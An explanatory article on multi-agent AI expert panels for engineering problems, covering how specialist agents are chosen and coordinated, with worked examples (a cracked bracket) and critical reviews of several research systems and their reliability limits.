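# AI expert panels for engineering problems: how specialist agents are chosen and how far their advice can be trusted

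## What is an AI expert panel for engineering problems?

An AI expert panel is a software system in which several AI agents, each acting as a specialist in one discipline, work on the same technical problem and produce a joint answer. An engineer describes a failure or a design question in ordinary language. The system chooses the specialists, collects their analyses and returns a diagnosis with proposed fixes. In January, for example, Mitsubishi Electric (2026) announced a system in which such agents argue with one another over security risks or production plans. The company says it is needed because hard decisions depend on a few people who are sometimes absent, and because compromise takes time. Mynavi News, a Japanese news site, reported that the company is working towards a commercial product from the 2026 fiscal year.

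### From language model to specialist agent

Every specialist on an AI expert panel runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) explain the mechanism for mechanical engineers in *DUCTILE*. The model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it takes in its instructions, the user's message and everything it has written so far, and calculates a probability for each token that could come next. A sampling rule picks one token, the software adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a stop signal. The text the model can draw on at any moment is its context window.

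Because of the sampling, a model can answer the same question differently on different days. Each token also builds on the ones before it, so a bad first guess is hard to undo. Developers have reduced this problem by training models to work on a scratchpad before they answer. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues give the example of asking how long three T-shirts take to dry if one takes five hours. A model that answers at once multiplies and gets fifteen hours, while one that uses a scratchpad can reconsider and arrive at five, because the shirts dry side by side.

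A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers give it instructions, some form of memory and tools. The instructions, or system prompt, come before the user's message and specify the goal, how to work and the format of the answer. Memory is mostly information that the software puts back into the context window. An off-the-shelf model has no built-in knowledge of a company's drawings, test reports or internal methods, so it works without them unless someone supplies them.

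Tools are programs that the model can call on, such as a materials database, a calculator or a simulation package. The model writes a request with the name of the tool and the inputs, and ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result. *DUCTILE* uses the example of the yield strength (the stress at which a metal starts to deform permanently) of Ti-6Al-4V, a common titanium alloy, at 400 °C. Without a tool, the model in the example gives the room-temperature value of about 880 megapascals, whereas with a database it gives 620. The first answer is about 40 per cent too high, and nothing in its wording would warn the reader. The result still depends on the request, so if the model had left out the temperature, the database could have returned a correct number for the wrong condition.

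Pradas-Gómez and colleagues adopt the definition that an agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model calls a tool to run a calculation, uses the result to choose the next step, and repeats this until it has an answer or can't make further progress.

Developers can make a specialist agent by giving a model one discipline's reference documents or software, or by training it further on the subject. The easiest method is a persona, a role assigned only through instructions, such as "you are a vibration engineer". In *Harnessing Multi-Agent LLMs for Complex Engineering Problem-Solving*, Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025) built an early panel of this kind to assess students' final-year design projects. Their sample persona consists of a role, a task, a few questions to ask about the proposal and a five-point marking scale. Such a persona can change what the model attends to and how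 it presents its answer, but it cannot supply a fatigue curve that the model never learned. An engineer who sees only the title "materials specialist" cannot tell whether the agent has a database of tested alloys or just a paragraph of instructions.

### The coordinator

A coordinator, which many papers call the orchestrator, assigns the work and combines the results. It is usually another language model with different instructions. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a paper on automated planning, the coordinator is prompted to read the agents' descriptions, examine the work so far and "decide which agent is best suited to act next". The coordinator therefore has only a line or two about each specialist, and little else to choose by if a description is vague or flattering.

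Coordinators differ in how much of the engineering they do themselves. The coordinator in *ODSA* (2026) sends tasks to fresh copies of the same model, each of which sees only the problem and its own task, and then accepts one of their solutions as the answer without ever attempting the problem itself. The coordinator in Mushtaq's panel acts more like a supervisor. It lists what each output should contain, checks the outputs against the list, and sends weak ones back or gives the task to another agent. *EngiAgent* (2026) divides the work by stage rather than by discipline, with separate agents to analyse the problem, model it, verify the model, solve it and evaluate the solution.

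### What engineers ask a panel for

Engineers mostly want to know why something failed, or how it might fail, and what to do about it. They had methods for answering these questions long before language models, and panels often borrow the names of these methods in their output. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, publishes guides to the best-known ones.

Root-cause analysis examines an event that has already happened. IEC's *Root cause analysis (RCA)* (2015) applies the term to any systematic process for identifying the factors that contributed to the event, with the aim of looking beyond the obvious symptoms.

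Engineers use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to anticipate failures. It usually produces a table that lists the ways a part or process step could fail (the failure modes), what each failure would do to the part and the larger system, and what could cause it. According to IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), the purpose is to find out where some treatment is necessary.

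A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured search for deviations in a process. A team goes through the design part by part, applying guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse" to what the designer intended. For each resulting deviation, such as "no flow" or "reverse flow", the team asks what could cause it and what would follow.

All of these can lead to a mitigation, which is a change to a design, process or operation that is meant to make a failure less likely or less harmful. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) distinguishes a treatment, which is an activity to improve the control of a risk, from a control, which is already in place, and notes that even controls do not always have the intended or assumed effect. A panel's proposal is at an earlier stage than either because nobody has implemented it yet.

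### One request, from problem to proposal

In this invented example, an aluminium bracket 4 mm thick carries an electronics box on a pump skid, the steel frame that holds a pump and its motor. The bracket is a cantilever, so it is supported at only one end, and the box hangs out beyond that support. The pump starts often, and after some months the bracket cracks. The maintenance engineer describes this to an AI expert panel and asks for the cause and a fix.

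The coordinator first selects the specialists, a step that many papers call routing. It compares the problem statement with the pool, which is the full set of specialist agents that the system could consult, and picks a roster for this problem. Here the words "aluminium", "bracket" and "cracks" lead it to a materials agent, a structures agent and a manufacturing agent. It does not consult a vibration agent, perhaps because the pool contains none, or perhaps because the engineer never wrote the word "vibration". Either way, the engineer sees the same three names. If the problem does need that discipline, vibration is a missed specialist. Other systems have no fixed pool. Mynavi News describes how Mitsubishi Electric's software generates the expert agents from the topic and conditions that the user enters. This software isn't limited to a fixed list, but it still has to work out from the user's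 words which disciplines matter.

Each agent then analyzes the problem separately. The materials agent attributes the crack to fatigue, the gradual growth of a crack under repeated loading. The structures agent points out that bending stress in a cantilever is highest near the support, and that a thicker plate would carry the same load at a lower stress. The manufacturing agent reports that the workshop can make the part in 5 mm sheet without new tooling.

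Then the agents may exchange views. In Mitsubishi Electric's design, a facilitator agent controls the order of speaking, and each expert agent receives a prompt specifying which claims to attack or support. Not every system has this step. In *ORCH* (2026), each agent answers separately, and a merging component then combines the answers. In the bracket case, the exchange is short. The structures agent adopts the materials agent's finding of fatigue, and the manufacturing agent adopts the structures agent's thicker plate.

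Finally, the coordinator merges the contributions into one answer. *ORCH* works on questions with a fixed set of options, where merging means choosing one. An engineering panel has to combine several paragraphs of diagnosis into a single account, which is harder and can easily obscure a doubt. The engineer with the cracked bracket receives a clear page: repeated starts caused fatigue near the support, and the mitigation is to replace the 4 mm bracket with a 5 mm one. All three agents support it.

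Some systems let the user see the discussion behind such a page. Mitsubishi Electric's software, according to Mynavi News, compiles minutes that let the user trace how the discussion reached its conclusion. Minutes would help the engineer see that one agent identified fatigue and the others adopted its finding. They would help less with the vibration agent, because minutes contain only what the participants contributed.

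### The human panels that it imitates

Engineers have long put problems to groups of specialists. In a design review, people from several disciplines challenge a design before the project moves on. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) brings together a similar mix of people under a study leader. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method for forecasting in the 1950s, and it keeps the experts apart. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone, a facilitator circulates the answers without names, and the experts revise their views in further rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. An AI panel borrows from all of these methods. Its separate analyses resemble a first Delphi round, the exchange between agents resembles a review meeting, and the coordinator takes the place of the facilitator.

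An AI expert panel resembles a human panel in its procedure, but a human panel also depends on its members. According to IEC's guide to HAZOP, a study relies on a leader with training and experience, and on specialists from various disciplines with suitable skills and experience, who show "intuition and good judgement". An AI panel can copy the agenda of such a meeting almost exactly and still lack the members' skills, experience and judgement.

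Human experts bring separate experience to a panel. A vibration engineer and a metallurgist have spent their careers on different failures, so one may have often seen what the other overlooks. Mushtaq and colleagues justify their AI panel by the "wisdom of crowds", the idea that large groups of diverse and independent people can reach better decisions than any single expert. But their eight agents run mainly on one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and differ in their personas, so it is doubtful that they are independent. *ORCH* partly addresses this problem by using models from three providers, because any single model may have systematic biases. However, models from different companies may still have learned from much of the same text.

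Human reviewers also have credentials that others can check, such as a degree, a professional licence in some countries, or twenty years of work on the same type of pump. Mitsubishi Electric defines its expert AI agents as having advanced expertise and judgement in specific fields, but this is the maker's own description. To rely on it, a user would want test results for the discipline in question.

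Agents also bear no responsibility for their advice. A human reviewer who approves a bracket puts a name to the decision and may have to answer for it, which is a strong reason to ask for one more calculation. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues, whose system does structural analysis for an aerospace manufacturer, state that it "delegates execution but not responsibility", and they require engineers to review its plans and sign off its outputs. This is sensible, but it is easiest to apply when the engineer could have done the analysis personally, and people consult a panel largely because the problem is outside their own discipline. The maintenance engineer who signs for the new bracket is then responsible for a judgement about structures and materials that he or she may be poorly placed to review.

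Human panels are flawed too. Experts defer to seniority, get tired in long meetings and overlook relevant disciplines. Many small firms could never assemble a design review for one cracked bracket, so their realistic alternative to an AI panel may be a single engineer's guess.

The engineer still has to decide whether to order the 5 mm part, and the panel's advice could be wrong for several reasons. The coordinator may have left out a discipline relevant to the problem. The structures agent may write like an expert in its subject without being competent in it. If the materials agent was wrong about the cause, its mistake may have passed to the other two agents, which took its finding as a premise. This is called error spread. Three agents that run on one model may also agree either because the evidence is good or because they all make the same mistake, known as a shared error. If they share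 an error, their agreement is worth little more than one opinion.

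## How do the agents in a panel work together?

The agents in a panel pass text and files to one another, and the route these take affects which mistakes the panel can catch. In the bracket example, the materials agent sent its finding to the structures agent and never got it back, so no later step could correct it. Some panels can instead return faulty work to the stage where the fault arose. Others put a chief engineer in charge of the disciplines or make the agents argue with one another. One system runs the same problem several times and compares the answers.

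### Returning work to the stage that went wrong

*EngiAgent* divides its agents by stage rather than by discipline, and it handles problems that an engineer could write as equations. In one of its test problems, two conventional generators, a wind farm and a storage unit in a small electricity market have to meet demand in each of eight hours. The user wants to know how much each unit should produce and when the storage unit should charge.

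The analyser reads the description and lists the decisions, data, limits and goal. The modeller writes a program from that list. Before the program runs, the verifier compares it with the original problem. The verifier rejects a program that reverses the goal, leaves out a basic physical law or changes the data, but it accepts a constraint that is merely written in a different form. The solver then runs the program within limits on time and computing resources. Finally, the evaluator assesses the description, the program and the results together, and either releases the solution or calls for another attempt.

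*EngiAgent*'s coordinator can send a problem from any agent to any other, whereas a fixed pipeline sends it back to the beginning when the final result is poor. If the program stops because of a wrong index, the modeller can repair it. If the analyser misread the storage capacity, rewriting the program wouldn't help, so the coordinator can return the problem to the analyser. The coordinator bases these decisions on engineering guidelines and a record of earlier errors. When the same failure keeps happening, the software forces a switch to a different agent so that two agents can't pass the same fault back and forth indefinitely.

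The developers tested the system on 53 problems they had adapted from peer-reviewed papers: 21 on markets and bidding, 12 on scheduling, 10 on planning and design, and 10 on control. Their main measure was feasibility, which means that a solution keeps to the data in the problem and breaks none of the mandatory constraints. They checked the numbers against the constraints, and human experts confirmed the result.

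This is a modest standard. In the electricity problem, the experts disagreed at first over whether the storage unit had to end the eight hours as full as it began. They decided that it did not, because the problem did not include that requirement. A schedule can therefore pass even if it leaves the storage empty at the end or is needlessly expensive.

For comparison, the developers used a single prompt and three agent systems, which they adapted from machine-learning research, data science and mathematical modelling. The table gives the number of feasible solutions out of 53.

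| Underlying model | Best rival | *EngiAgent* with a fixed pipeline | *EngiAgent* with free routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 (8%) | 25 (47%) | 34 (64%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 (4%) | 21 (40%) | 27 (51%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15 (28%) | 36 (68%) | 40 (75%) |

The fixed pipeline alone produced most of the gain. Free routing raised the score by nine, six and four problems out of 53 on the three models, and a difference of four could easily be chance. *EngiAgent*'s lead over the rival systems is much larger, but the comparison favoured it because its developers wrote the benchmark and the rivals were not designed for this work. *EngiAgent* also cost about 51 cents and took 11 minutes per problem on GPT-4o, compared with 2 cents and under 2 minutes for the single prompt, so some of its advantage over that prompt may come from extra computing alone. All three models are now well behind the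 leading ones, so the absolute scores would probably be different today.

The way the system fails may matter more to an engineer than its overall score, because a wrong number can end up in a design, while a missing answer loses some time. Across the three models, *EngiAgent* with free routing produced 105 numerical answers, of which 101 were feasible. On most of the problems it could not solve, it returned no number. The data-science rival on GPT-4o produced 33 numerical answers, of which only three were feasible. The verifier seems to be an important reason for the difference. When the developers removed it in a test on GPT-4o, feasibility fell sharply.

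The same experiments show that a well-written solution may not be feasible. On DeepSeek-V3, the mathematical-modelling rival averaged 8.1 out of 10 for its modelling and reasoning, compared with 7.2 for *EngiAgent*, but only three of its solutions were feasible, compared with 40 of *EngiAgent*'s. A solution can exceed a generator's capacity without the prose showing it. *EngiAgent*'s own evaluator is a language model too, and when a user runs the system on a new problem, no expert checks the result as they did for the benchmark.

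### A chief engineer over discipline agents

*Engineering.ai* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel organised like an engineering office. A Chief Engineer agent plans the project and assigns the work to four agents for aerodynamics, acoustics, structures and optimisation. These four agents all run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These agents share results through files, rather than exchanging opinions as agents in other panels do. The aerodynamics agent simulates the air flow and writes the forces on the wing to a file. The Chief Engineer tells the structures agent where to find that file, and the structures agent applies the forces as loads in its own simulation. Unlike with a conversation, an engineer can open the file afterwards and see exactly which loads the structures agent used. However, any error in the forces also carries over into the structural simulation.

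Xu and colleagues tested the system on a wing for a small drone. They asked in ordinary language for a light, quiet and efficient aluminium wing, 200 mm long with a chord (the distance from front edge to back edge) of 100 mm. The Chief Engineer retrieved 25 publications, chose four standard wing profiles and planned 12 flow simulations at different speeds and angles. The acoustics agent estimated the noise for each. The Chief Engineer then scored the profiles, weighting aerodynamic efficiency at 60 per cent and noise at 40 per cent, and selected the most curved one, NACA 4412.

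Next, the structures agent built and analysed 432 versions of that wing with different internal dimensions. The optimisation agent fitted a statistical model to the results and used it to search for better dimensions between the ones already tried. The whole process took two to three hours. The sequence is fixed and ends with the optimised design. If a simulation fails, the software reads the error log, applies a prepared repair such as a coarser mesh, and retries up to three times.

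All 432 structural runs finished without a meshing failure, a solver failure or human help. Xu and colleagues say this validates the system as trustworthy. The result is useful for engineers who have to repair meshes. Xu and colleagues also collect figures showing that other systems that automate flow simulations complete roughly 82 to 88 per cent of their test cases, although those cases vary more than 432 versions of one wing.

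A simulation can run without failures and still give a wrong answer. A meshing program divides a shape into thousands of small elements, and a solver then calculates the stress in each element and reports failure if it cannot reach a stable result. If someone enters a load of 10 newtons where the true load is 100, the mesh is identical and the solver still finishes, but in a simple elastic analysis the stress comes out ten times too low. A run without failures shows that the software could solve the problem it was given, but someone has to compare the result with a measurement or a separate calculation to find out whether it was the right problem.

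This matters because the published Reynolds numbers do not match the requested wing. The Reynolds number, which largely determines how air flows around a wing, is the speed times the chord divided by the air's kinematic viscosity (about 0.000015 square metres per second at room temperature). For a 100 mm chord at 25 metres per second, it is about 167,000. The Chief Engineer's table of simulations lists 291,000 for this chord and speed, and its values at 30 and 35 metres per second are too high by the same ratio. All three would fit a chord of 175 mm, so the agents may have simulated a larger wing than requested, or the table may be wrong. Either way, the simulations finished without reporting an error.

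The choice of profile also has problems. The Chief Engineer never tested two profiles at the same speed and angle, so the winner may have done better partly because of its test conditions. At each speed, the noise estimates for all four profiles were identical to a tenth of a decibel. Xu and colleagues conclude that noise depends on speed and hardly at all on shape. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the noise calculation had never received the information about shape, and a human acoustician would want to rule that out first.

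The main improvement Xu and colleagues report is an 18 per cent reduction in peak stress, from 274 to 224 megapascals. The second figure is the statistical model's prediction, with a stated uncertainty of ±51 megapascals, slightly more than the whole improvement. They give this prediction as their result, although their published workflow includes a final structural simulation of the chosen design, and one more run would have been enough to replace it.

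Xu and colleagues compared two of the agents with measurements. They tested the aerodynamics agent against wind-tunnel data at a Reynolds number of six million, roughly 15 to 20 times the values in the drone study. Agreement was good at small angles, but errors were larger near stall, where the flow separates from the wing. The acoustics agent's typical errors were between 4 and 6 decibels, which is more than the difference in noise between the slowest and fastest drone speeds, about 3 decibels. Xu and colleagues report no such comparison for the structures agent and no test of a physical wing. They acknowledge that the language model sometimes makes physically implausible suggestions and that the system therefore needs robust validation.

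### Structured argument

Objection is the main activity in Mitsubishi Electric's system, whereas no agent in the drone study had the job of objecting to the Chief Engineer's plan. The software generates the expert agents and a graph of their debate, which guides the agents' prompts and the facilitator's choice of speaker. According to Mynavi News, each point in the graph is a claim by one of the agents, and each line shows that one claim rebuts or supports another. The software also searches the web and selects material for the agents as the debate develops.

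After reading the minutes, the user can ask the system questions in a chat or extend the debate with another topic. Mitsubishi Electric's announcement includes no rule for when a debate ends if the user doesn't intervene.

The graph comes from a branch of logic that studies argumentation frameworks. In the standard version, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung set out in 1995, a framework consists of a set of claims and a list of which claims attack which. A simple rule then determines which claims to accept. A claim stands if nothing attacks it, or if accepted claims defeat everything that attacks it. The cracked bracket gives an example with three claims:

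- A: Replacing the 4 mm bracket with a 5 mm one will stop the cracking.
- B: The thicker bracket has a higher natural frequency, which may match the pump's running speed and make the vibration worse. (B attacks A.)
- C: Measurements show that the new natural frequency would be far from the running speed. (C attacks B.)

Nothing attacks C, so C stands. C defeats B, so A stands as well. Without C, B would stand and defeat A. If B also attacked C, for instance by disputing the measurements, a cautious version of the rule would leave all three undecided. Mitsubishi Electric's framework includes support as well as attack. The company explains how it uses the framework to create agents and manage turns, but not whether a rule like this one determines the conclusion.

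Such a structure makes an unanswered objection visible. A merged summary might omit claim B, but a graph keeps it as a point with nothing against it. However, the rule depends only on which claims attack which, not on their content. A is accepted even if an agent made up the measurements in C. And if no agent knows enough about vibration to raise B, A has no attackers and is accepted immediately.

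The agents also argue because they are instructed to. When a colleague in a design review objects without being asked, the objection is some evidence of a problem. An agent prompted to attack a claim will attack it whether or not it has a weakness, so the user has to judge each objection on its merits.

Mitsubishi Electric compares its method to generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces examples, another judges them, and both improve by competing. The comparison is limited because the judging model in those networks learns from real examples, such as photographs, of what the output should look like. A debate about a production plan has no comparable supply of correct answers, and without them, competition may reward the more persuasive agent over the one that is right.

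The company has published no performance measurements. In its announcement, it claims that the system produces deeper insights and better conclusions than cooperative systems, but it gives no test problems, scores or comparison, and it describes internal demonstrations as a future step. The company bases its claim that the system is the first of its kind in manufacturing on its own research. For now, the system is best treated as an interesting design whose advice nobody outside the company has been able to assess.

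### Repeated solvers and a comparer

In one undergraduate problem, a heavy ball rests on a hinged beam, and a rope runs from the ball over a pulley and down to the beam. The task is to find how hard the ball presses on the beam. OpenAI's o4-mini model, at its high reasoning setting, gets the right answer in about 85 per cent of runs. Patera and Abeyaratne (2025), in *An N-Plus-1 GPT Agency for Critical Solution of Mechanical Engineering Analysis Problems*, use the inconsistency between runs as a source of information.

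Patera and Abeyaratne's system gives the problem to N copies of the same solver agent rather than to specialists in different disciplines. The copies work without seeing one another's answers. The software then joins the N solutions into one file and passes it to a single comparer agent, the "plus one". The comparer groups the solutions that amount to the same answer, looks for errors and recommends one solution, with reasons. There are no further rounds, and the user receives the recommendation together with all the original solutions. Most of their examples use two or ten solvers, and they suggest two or three for ordinary use.

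The case for this design goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one juror, and it becomes more reliable as the jury grows.

Suppose each run has a probability of 0.8 of being right, and that out of eight runs, six give answer A and two give answer B. One of the two answers is correct. If it is A, six runs succeeded and two failed, and the probability of that particular pattern is 0.8⁶ × 0.2². If it is B, two runs succeeded and six failed, and the probability is 0.8² × 0.2⁶. The first probability is 4⁴, or 256, times the second. If nothing else favours either answer, the odds are 256 to 1 that A is correct, a probability of 99.6 per cent.

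In general, if p is the probability that one run is right and d is the majority's lead in votes, then

probability that the majority is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^d)

The chance that the majority is right depends only on its lead, so a vote of six to two is as reliable as one of four to none. A vote of three to one has a lead of two, which gives the majority a 94.1 per cent chance of being right when each agent's own chance, p, is 0.8.

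The majority answer is likely to be right only if p is above one half for the problem in question. If each run has only a 0.3 probability of being right, the formula gives a six-to-two majority about a 3 per cent chance of being correct. The user sees six solvers agree whether p is high or low. Statistically independent runs can still share a blind spot, because a gap in the model's knowledge lowers p for all of them.

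Nobody knows p for a new problem. Patera and Abeyaratne suggest estimating it from the share of runs that agree, but this is circular, because the share is only informative if p is already above one half. They acknowledge this and recommend first measuring the model's average success on a set of similar problems with known answers. On their small sets of problems from MIT courses in mechanics and heat transfer, the average was close to 1. This helps, but a model that succeeds on 95 problems out of 100 can still fail almost every time on the other five.

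Their examples show that the comparer does more than count votes. In one problem, on finding the force at a joint in an assembly of three pinned members, eight of ten solvers chose the correct option. The comparer recommended that option, located the error in the other two solutions, and criticised one of the eight correct solutions for incomplete reasoning.

In another example, two solvers predicted how quickly a cold apple warms up on a kitchen counter. Only one included thermal radiation, which brought its prediction closer to a measured result. The comparer had no majority to follow, but it preferred the more complete solution. Patera and Abeyaratne argue that recognising a missing piece of physics is easier than recalling it unprompted, so a single good solution may expose the fault in several bad ones.

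Sometimes the solvers disagree because the question is incomplete. When two solvers were asked for the force at which a ruler buckles under the palm of a hand, one treated both ends as pinned and the other treated one end as free. The description allows either reading, but the comparer recommended one of the two, and Patera and Abeyaratne concede that the comparer was too rigid. An engineer with this problem would have learned more from the disagreement than from the recommendation, because the disagreement shows the need to check how the ruler's ends are held.

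However, if every solver leaves out the same physics, the comparer has no better solution to recognise. Patera and Abeyaratne give the example of a common textbook statement that radiation matters only at high temperatures, which is false for an object that gains or loses heat mainly by natural convection, like the apple. They expect that the system may return an incorrect answer without warning where the literature is wrong or missing the relevant physics. The only remedy they offer is to add the missing knowledge to the solvers' instructions.

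The researchers state that the system significantly outperformed single runs on the course problems, but they publish worked examples rather than overall scores. They also restrict it to initial analysis, the simplified calculations that engineers do early in a design. The mathematics is clear and the examples are instructive, but it is still unknown how much the method helps across a large set of engineering problems.

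### Commercial tools and access to physics solvers

Engineering software companies have begun to add their own agents. Synopsys has agents for chip design, and Siemens has agents that verify circuit-board designs. Siemens tested its agents on 112 signal channels, the paths that carry signals between components, but there are no measurements from customers yet. A supplier's test can show that a tool works on the supplier's example, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the agents would miss a fault in someone else's board.

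A buyer should ask which programs a panel's agents can run. Among the research systems, only Xu and colleagues' agents call physics solvers, which calculate air flow and stress from established equations. *EngiAgent* runs optimisation software on equations its modeller agent writes, so the software enforces an energy balance only if the modeller included one. Patera and Abeyaratne's solver agents write short Python programs for their arithmetic, which prevents calculation errors but not a wrong choice of method. Mitsubishi Electric describes its agents as searching for documents and arguing about them.

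Agents that only discuss a problem can be useful, particularly for raising causes that the engineer had not considered, but they cannot work out how large an effect is. They could tell the maintenance engineer that a thicker bracket is stiffer and that its natural frequency will rise. A panel with a structural solver could calculate the natural frequency at both thicknesses and compare the results with the pump's running speed, provided that someone told it the weight of the box and how the bracket is fixed to the skid.

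## How does the system choose which specialists to consult?

Before the agents on a panel exchange anything, the software decides which ones to involve. In the bracket example, this decision ensured that no agent would ask about vibration, and the user never saw it being made.

### The task

*Set-Valued Routing for Language-Model Agent Systems* (2026) states the problem formally. For a request x in ordinary language, some set of agents G(x) from a fixed pool would cover everything the request needs. The router, the program that selects the agents, receives x but not G(x) and must return its own set. A good set covers G(x) and contains few other agents, because each one adds expense and delay. The paper's example is a pool of 12 agents for data work, of which five fetch data, four analyse it and three present the results.

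Some questions, such as how to convert inches to millimetres, don't need a specialist. The router that Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Generalized Routing* falls back on a plain language model when no agent fits. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience*, base the decision on past cases. They ran a plain model and a full agent on the same 87 questions and stored the answers and response times. When a new question arrives, a language model looks at the most similar stored cases and decides whether the agent is worth the wait. The store doesn't record which answers were correct, so a fast wrong answer from the plain model can lead the system to skip the agent on similar questions.

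The first choice also need not be final. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats routing as a series of decisions. At each step, the router either sends the problem and the answers so far to another candidate, or stops and combines the answers it has. The candidates are language models rather than specialists, but a panel could work the same way, consulting a materials agent and reading its finding before deciding whether to consult a vibration agent.

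Choosing a set of agents is harder than choosing one. With 12 agents, there are 12 ways to pick one but 4,096 (2¹²) possible sets. A router that picks one agent only has to find the best match, while a router that picks a set has to assess every agent and decide when to stop adding them. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), 120 test queries needed 277 consultations, an average of 2.31 each. A version that sent each query to one agent covered about a third of those consultations, and would have covered only 120 of them (43 per cent) even if it had always picked a correct agent.

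Choosing specialists is harder for an engineering fault than for a request that names the jobs to be done, such as a trend and a chart. A report of a cracked bracket describes only a symptom, and the relevant disciplines depend on the cause, which nobody knows yet. Vibration matters a great deal if the pump shakes the bracket near its natural frequency, but much less if the box was too heavy. The router therefore has to guess the cause before it can choose the agents that will diagnose it.

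### Fixed rosters, keywords and text matching

Some panels avoid the problem by using the same roster every time. The Chief Engineer in Xu and colleagues' drone study always has agents for aerodynamics, acoustics, structures and optimisation. Because the roster is fixed, a badly written report can't affect which agents are chosen. However, a problem outside the four disciplines still goes to the same four agents. *DHCG* (2026) gives this lack of coverage as a reason to build the team while the work is under way.

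Keyword rules use a little information from the request. A rule might add the vibration agent whenever a report contains "vibration", "resonance" or "rattle". Guo and colleagues describe such rules as simple and efficient but poor at handling inputs their writers did not foresee. One advantage for engineers is that anyone can read the rule and see why it left an agent out. Adding "pump" to the list would catch the bracket report but would also bring in the vibration agent for every report of a leaking pump seal.

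Text embeddings allow a router to match by meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained model calculates from a passage of text. Passages with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The software calculates one list, p, for the problem and another, d, for each agent's description, and then compares their directions:

cosine similarity = (p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ) / (length of p × length of d)

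The result is close to 1 when the two lists point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. The router picks either every agent that scores above a threshold or a fixed number of the highest scorers. *EvoRoute* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation with a threshold to find past tasks that resemble a new one, but it then chooses a language model rather than a discipline.

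With embeddings, a report of "shaking" can match an agent for "vibration". But an embedding represents the whole report as one list of numbers, so a discipline that matters because of a single detail may score poorly. The match also depends on how someone described the agent, which may be a poor guide to how well it works. *AgentSearchBench* (2026) compared agents' descriptions with results from running them and found a persistent gap between them. Search performance dropped substantially when the search began from a high-level task description instead of a specific request. Fault reports are often closer to high-level descriptions.

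### Asking a language model to choose

According to Guo and colleagues, the most common method now is to give a language model the problem and the agents' descriptions and ask it to choose. The model can connect a pump with vibration even if the link appears in neither text, but it may not do so in every run.

Guo and colleagues also report that language models are still unreliable at selecting from large pools, where many agents have overlapping functions. They group the agents by function and narrow the choice before the model names one. The software then blocks the tokens for all the other agents, so the model cannot write their names. This prevents some poor choices, but it makes an early mistake permanent. If the software has narrowed the choice for the cracked bracket to a materials and structures group, the model can no longer choose an agent from a vibration group, however good its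 reasoning.

### Training a router on past outcomes

A router can also learn from the results of its choices. In *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers*, Kondapalli, Ng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to choose among 11 search agents covering subjects such as finance, patents and physics. These agents search for documents rather than do engineering, but the paper gives the reward function, the formula that scores each choice during training.

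The model chooses its specialists by writing a single number. Each agent has a value that is a power of two, from 1 for web, 2 for academic and 4 for finance up to 1,024 for physics. The model writes the sum of the chosen agents' values, so 3 can only mean web and academic.

Training has two stages. First the model learns to copy labels for tens of thousands of queries, which larger language models supplied. Then it makes its own choices on 11,000 queries. The chosen agents carry out the search, the reward function scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring choices more likely. The total reward is

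R = λ₁ × (quality of the choice) + λ₂ × (quality of the results)

The two weights add up to 1, and λ₁ is the larger. For the quality of the results, a language model judges how relevant and trustworthy the documents are. The quality of the choice is a weighted average of three scores, for the agents, the date range and the search keywords. The score for the agents, P, determines what kind of roster the router learns to prefer:

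P = b + α₊ × (number of correct specialists) − α₋ × (number of wrong specialists) − ρ

Here b is a starting value. The last term, ρ, applies only if the query needed a specialist and the router chose none. The software keeps P between 0 and 1. Kondapalli and colleagues set α₋ higher than α₊, so choosing a wrong specialist lowers P more than choosing a correct one raises it. This discourages the router from choosing too many specialists.

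They don't publish the values, so the table uses invented ones (b = 0.4, α₊ = 0.2, α₋ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.4) for a version of the bracket problem that needs expertise in materials, structures and vibration, but not manufacturing.

| Roster | Calculation | P |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.4 − 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Manufacturing | 0.4 − 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Materials | 0.4 + 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Materials, structures | 0.4 + 0.4 | 0.8 |
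| Materials, structures, manufacturing | 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Materials, structures, vibration | 0.4 + 0.6 | 1.0 |

A router that chooses materials and structures but misses vibration scores 0.8. It forgoes the 0.2 it could have earned for vibration but avoids the penalty ρ, which applies only to empty rosters. With these values, even a roster containing only the wrong specialist scores slightly better than an empty one.

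Now suppose the router has chosen materials and structures and puts the probability that the problem needs vibration at q. Adding the vibration agent gains α₊ with probability q and loses α₋ with probability 1 − q. On average, this raises P only if

q > α₋ / (α₊ + α₋)

With the invented values, q has to exceed 0.6. In general, the threshold is above one half when α₋ is larger than α₊ and P stays within its limits. This part of the reward therefore trains the router to leave out a specialist that has an even chance of being needed. On a multidisciplinary problem, it favours choosing the two or three obvious disciplines over a complete roster.

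That makes sense for a search service, where an unnecessary source clutters the results. In fault diagnosis, missing a specialist is usually worse than consulting one unnecessarily. An unnecessary vibration agent adds a small charge and a paragraph to read, but leaving out one that was needed may lead to a second cracked bracket. An engineering router should therefore have α₋ well below α₊. With α₋ at 0.05 and α₊ at 0.2, for instance, it should add any specialist with more than a 20 per cent chance of being needed.

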